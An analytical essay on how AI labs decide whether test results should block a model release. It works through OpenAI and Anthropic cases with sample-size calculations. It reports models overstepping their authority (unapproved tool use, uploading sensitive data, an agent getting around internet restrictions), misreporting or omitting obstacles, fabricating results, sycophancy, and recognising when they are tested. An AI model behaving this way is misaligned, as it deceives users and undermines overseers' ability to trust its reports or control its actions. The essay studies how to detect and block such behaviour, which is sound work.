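Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it and later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

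More trials of the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. Adding more users to the A/B test would only have measured their approval more precisely. User approval had been part of the training reward, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. A model trained to get approval will probably get it in an A/B test too, so the good result was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

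OpenAI responded by promising to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

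### Blocking on a tester's doubts

The commitment to block on qualitative signals seems to conflict with requiring hundreds of trials before a test case may block a release. It would be strange if a tester's feeling could stop a release but a test case with 50 clean runs could not.

The two are easier to reconcile if we distinguish an automatic block from a temporary hold. An automatic block stops the release without anyone weighing the result, so the team needs to know in advance how often it will be wrong. A tester's report goes to people who can read the transcripts and ask questions, and the release only has to wait until they have an answer.

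The two also need different amounts of evidence. Showing that a fault is rare takes hundreds of trials, but a common fault shows up quickly. If a tester finds 6 of 20 conversations too flattering, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate starts at about 12%. That is enough to justify a closer look, even though the tester may have chosen unusual conversations or judged them strictly.

Suppose the team holds the release for up to three days, writes some sycophancy cases based on the tester's transcripts, and runs them on both the deployed version and the candidate. If the deployed version flatters the user in 10% of trials and the candidate does so in 40%, the formula for comparing two versions gives a sample size of about 31 trials each, which the team could run in an afternoon. The new cases then go into the exploratory pack and must meet the same requirements as any others before they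 become permanent blocking checks.

The decision is harder if the new cases show no difference and the tester still has doubts. OpenAI's account doesn't specify how strong a qualitative signal must be or who judges it. Letting any single objection block a release would stop too many releases. If ten testers each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a good model, about 65% of good models would face at least one objection. Someone outside the product team should probably decide whether to block and record the reasons, as with an override. The team can later check how often its testers were right.

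### Mental health tests for ChatGPT, October 2025

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that OpenAI would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its "baseline safety testing" for future releases. Emotional reliance means that a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations. The testing already covered suicide and self-harm.

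Each new subject has a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce a bad reply. Random sampling would be a slow way to collect them, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores for two versions of ChatGPT's default model. Each score is the share of replies that a language-model grader did not judge to violate OpenAI's policy.

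| Test set | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two tests didn't exist when the August version launched, so they could not have blocked it. OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores don't mean that the model mishandled most real conversations of this kind. Choosing those cases also makes a newer model look better, because a model with just as many faults could score higher if its faults appeared in different cases.

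OpenAI also estimated the improvement in real traffic and asked clinicians to rate replies. The table compares the reductions in undesirable replies. The first column is calculated from the test scores, and the other two are OpenAI's figures.

| Subject | Automated tests | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 90% | 65% | 39% |
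| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. They rated 507 to 677 replies per subject. The first two columns use the same baseline, and for the two new subjects the tests show a larger improvement than real traffic does. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the tests may resemble the training more closely than real conversations do. The traffic estimates are also uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these rare conversations before judging the replies.

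### How far the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. This range does not measure the automated grader's accuracy. Neither the announcement nor the addendum gives a figure for agreement between the grader and the clinicians.

The disagreement is too large for the illustrative staged policy, which required two experts to agree on 48 of 50 replies. Clinicians who agreed 75% of the time would agree on only 37 or 38. When experts differ that much, a score of 97.6% mostly shows that the replies satisfy the grader's instructions. A team could block deployment only for faults that nearly all clinicians recognise, such as confirming a user's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and keep the rest of the test, such as whether the reply was warm enough, as an advisory check.

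### Whether "baseline" means blocking

OpenAI uses "baseline" to mean a standard set of tests that it runs on new models, not the deployed version's results. It doesn't say that a low score on these tests stops a release, and it gives no pass mark.

The published scores rule out some simple criteria for blocking a release. If OpenAI applied one pass mark to every category in the main set of tests, it could have been no higher than 70.6%, the October version's score on threatening harassment. OpenAI also can't have blocked release over every decline, because the score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5% and the score on image prompts about planning attacks fell from 100% to 99.5%.

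Those two declines may be noise. False answers on a test of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, which is harder to dismiss because the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.1 points if the two sets of results were independent. OpenAI had promised in May to consider hallucination a blocking concern, but evidently it could still accept a somewhat higher rate, perhaps because the update greatly improved replies to people in distress.

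OpenAI has continued to publish results from mental health tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) both include tests in which an adversarial simulated user talks to the model. OpenAI therefore appears to run such tests regularly, but regular use alone makes them only advisory. OpenAI may have an unpublished internal rule that lets them block deployment.

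### Claude's serving bugs, August and September 2025

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so nothing blocked the sycophantic update. A few months later, Anthropic had relevant tests, but they were too noisy, and some apparently ran in the wrong place.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

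Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The other could exclude the most probable next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also tried the system themselves and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic doesn't specify which of these checks could block a release, but none stopped the bugs. It concluded that it had relied "too heavily on noisy evaluations". Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error caused by the bugs didn't always lead to a wrong final answer.

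A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect from an average score. Even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a score of 70% on a 1,000-question benchmark. A larger benchmark would help only if its requests took the same route as users' requests. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" suggests that its earlier evaluations did not fully follow that route.

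The 0.8% also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If the rate had been a constant 0.8% and each request had been routed independently, a user would have reached a 30% chance of this after about 45 requests. But the rate varied, and the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. Some users therefore had a much larger share of their requests misrouted than the average suggests. Because of this stickiness, a test of routing would need many separate sessions, not many requests in one.

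Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Besides testing on production systems, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The character check reduces noise without more trials. A working model almost never puts Thai script into an English answer about tax, so a single occurrence is strong evidence of a fault. Code can detect it reliably, as long as the test doesn't ask for a translation into Thai. By contrast, measuring a slight fall in general answer quality would take thousands of trials.

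### A prompt change in Claude Code, April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later problem with a different cause. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write long responses. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. It had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran.

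When users complained, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the change on 20 April.

Anthropic's account suggests that several weeks of testing missed the problem because the tests didn't cover the tasks that mattered, though the size of the original suite may have contributed. If the 3% was a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, detecting it with the error rates used earlier (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection) would take about 3,200 independent trials on each version. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error.

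A broader suite of, say, 20 evaluations with a 5% false-alarm rate on each would have a 64% chance of at least one false drop. The chance that the same evaluation would falsely show a drop for both models is much smaller, about 5% across all 20 if the errors are independent. Seeing the drop on both models therefore made it more credible. Reverting one instruction was also less disruptive than withholding a whole model, so Anthropic could reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

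Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse for some users that spring:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits, and it accepted the trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff.

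More trials would not have prevented either problem. In the first case, the evaluations detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. In the second, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that never waited that long could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

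Anthropic now plans to run a broad evaluation suite on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will also get a soak period (limited use before full release), a broader suite and a gradual rollout. More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

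These controls treat a prompt edit as a release, which is sensible given this episode. Anthropic doesn't specify how large a drop would block a change, so the decision may still depend on someone's judgement of the results, as it did with the reasoning default.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In the fifth episode, test results did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

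According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, GPT-6.1 Astra used external tools and services without asking for permission, misreported which actions it had taken, and showed more deception than its predecessors. In early 2025, OpenAI had mostly tracked such behaviour without blocking releases over it, so its practice had changed by the time it reportedly cancelled this one.

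Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain's comment that the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also be more willing to get around restrictions. If OpenAI had averaged persistence and compliance with restrictions into one score, the improvement in persistence could have hidden the compliance problem.

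It isn't clear whether the model failed a fixed rule or people weighed the results and decided against it. Jain spoke of a "bar" but also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. OpenAI's public explanation doesn't give a failure rate, a limit or the number of trials. The decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, but OpenAI said that this was a different model.

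OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having it respond to real tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a still earlier one, a method it calls deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of the coding tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It did this more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI described the absolute number as low.

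Whether one in 400 is low depends on how many tasks the agent performs and what it does when it misbehaves. OpenAI's examples of misbehavior included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. To distinguish a rate of 0.25% from 0.1% with the same error rates as before, a team would need about 13,300 tasks on each version. A few dozen handwritten cases are enough only if they are hard enough to make the misbehavior much more common.

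OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, use further training to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version came out nearly two months later, on 17 November 2026. This release shows that OpenAI does not block every regression, even in honesty. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models are similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when they report their work.

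Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is investigating what causes the omissions. The models were also less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in early tests. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after seeing those results, but it released the models while still investigating the omissions.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, and the omissions resemble one of them, how the model communicated about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may omit less than GPT-6.1 Astra did, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false claim about what the model has done. OpenAI may also have decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it tended to exceed its authority. Or OpenAI may have accepted more risk with GPT-6.2 Astra because it wanted a new model on the market. Without figures for GPT-6.1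 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell which of these explanations is right.

OpenAI's deception tests seem to have changed between system cards. The September card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on deception in coding, while the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have one on "blocker deception". "Blocker" here presumably means an obstacle in the model's work, not a reason to block a release. OpenAI may have turned a fault it found in one model into a standing test for the next, or it may only have renamed an existing test.

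GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the measured failure rate is too low. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, because recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. But the risk is a good reason to include realistic tasks, such as those in deployment simulation, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

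### Capability thresholds and release limits

OpenAI publishes named thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these work differently from a limit on failures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI describes this level in words rather than as a test score. When the model reached it, OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

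In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and acknowledged that they would hinder some legitimate security research. Since the capability is already known, a check that can block deployment of such a model has to test the restrictions by measuring how often malicious requests get through.

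OpenAI and Anthropic explained the five episodes without giving a failure rate that would stop a release. There are reasonable arguments for keeping such limits private or flexible. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools change, and it deliberately keeps its test sets too hard for a model to pass completely. A 90% pass mark could therefore become stricter or looser whenever the test set changed. A public limit might also encourage developers to tune a model until it just passes.

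A company could deal with the first problem by publishing each limit with the version of the test set, the number of trials and the rule for uncertain results. On the emotional reliance test, for example, a score of 97.6% on 1,000 independent conversations gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.6% to 3.5% for the failure rate on that set, if the grader is right. The October version would clearly meet a 5% limit and miss a 1% limit, but a 3% limit would call for more trials.
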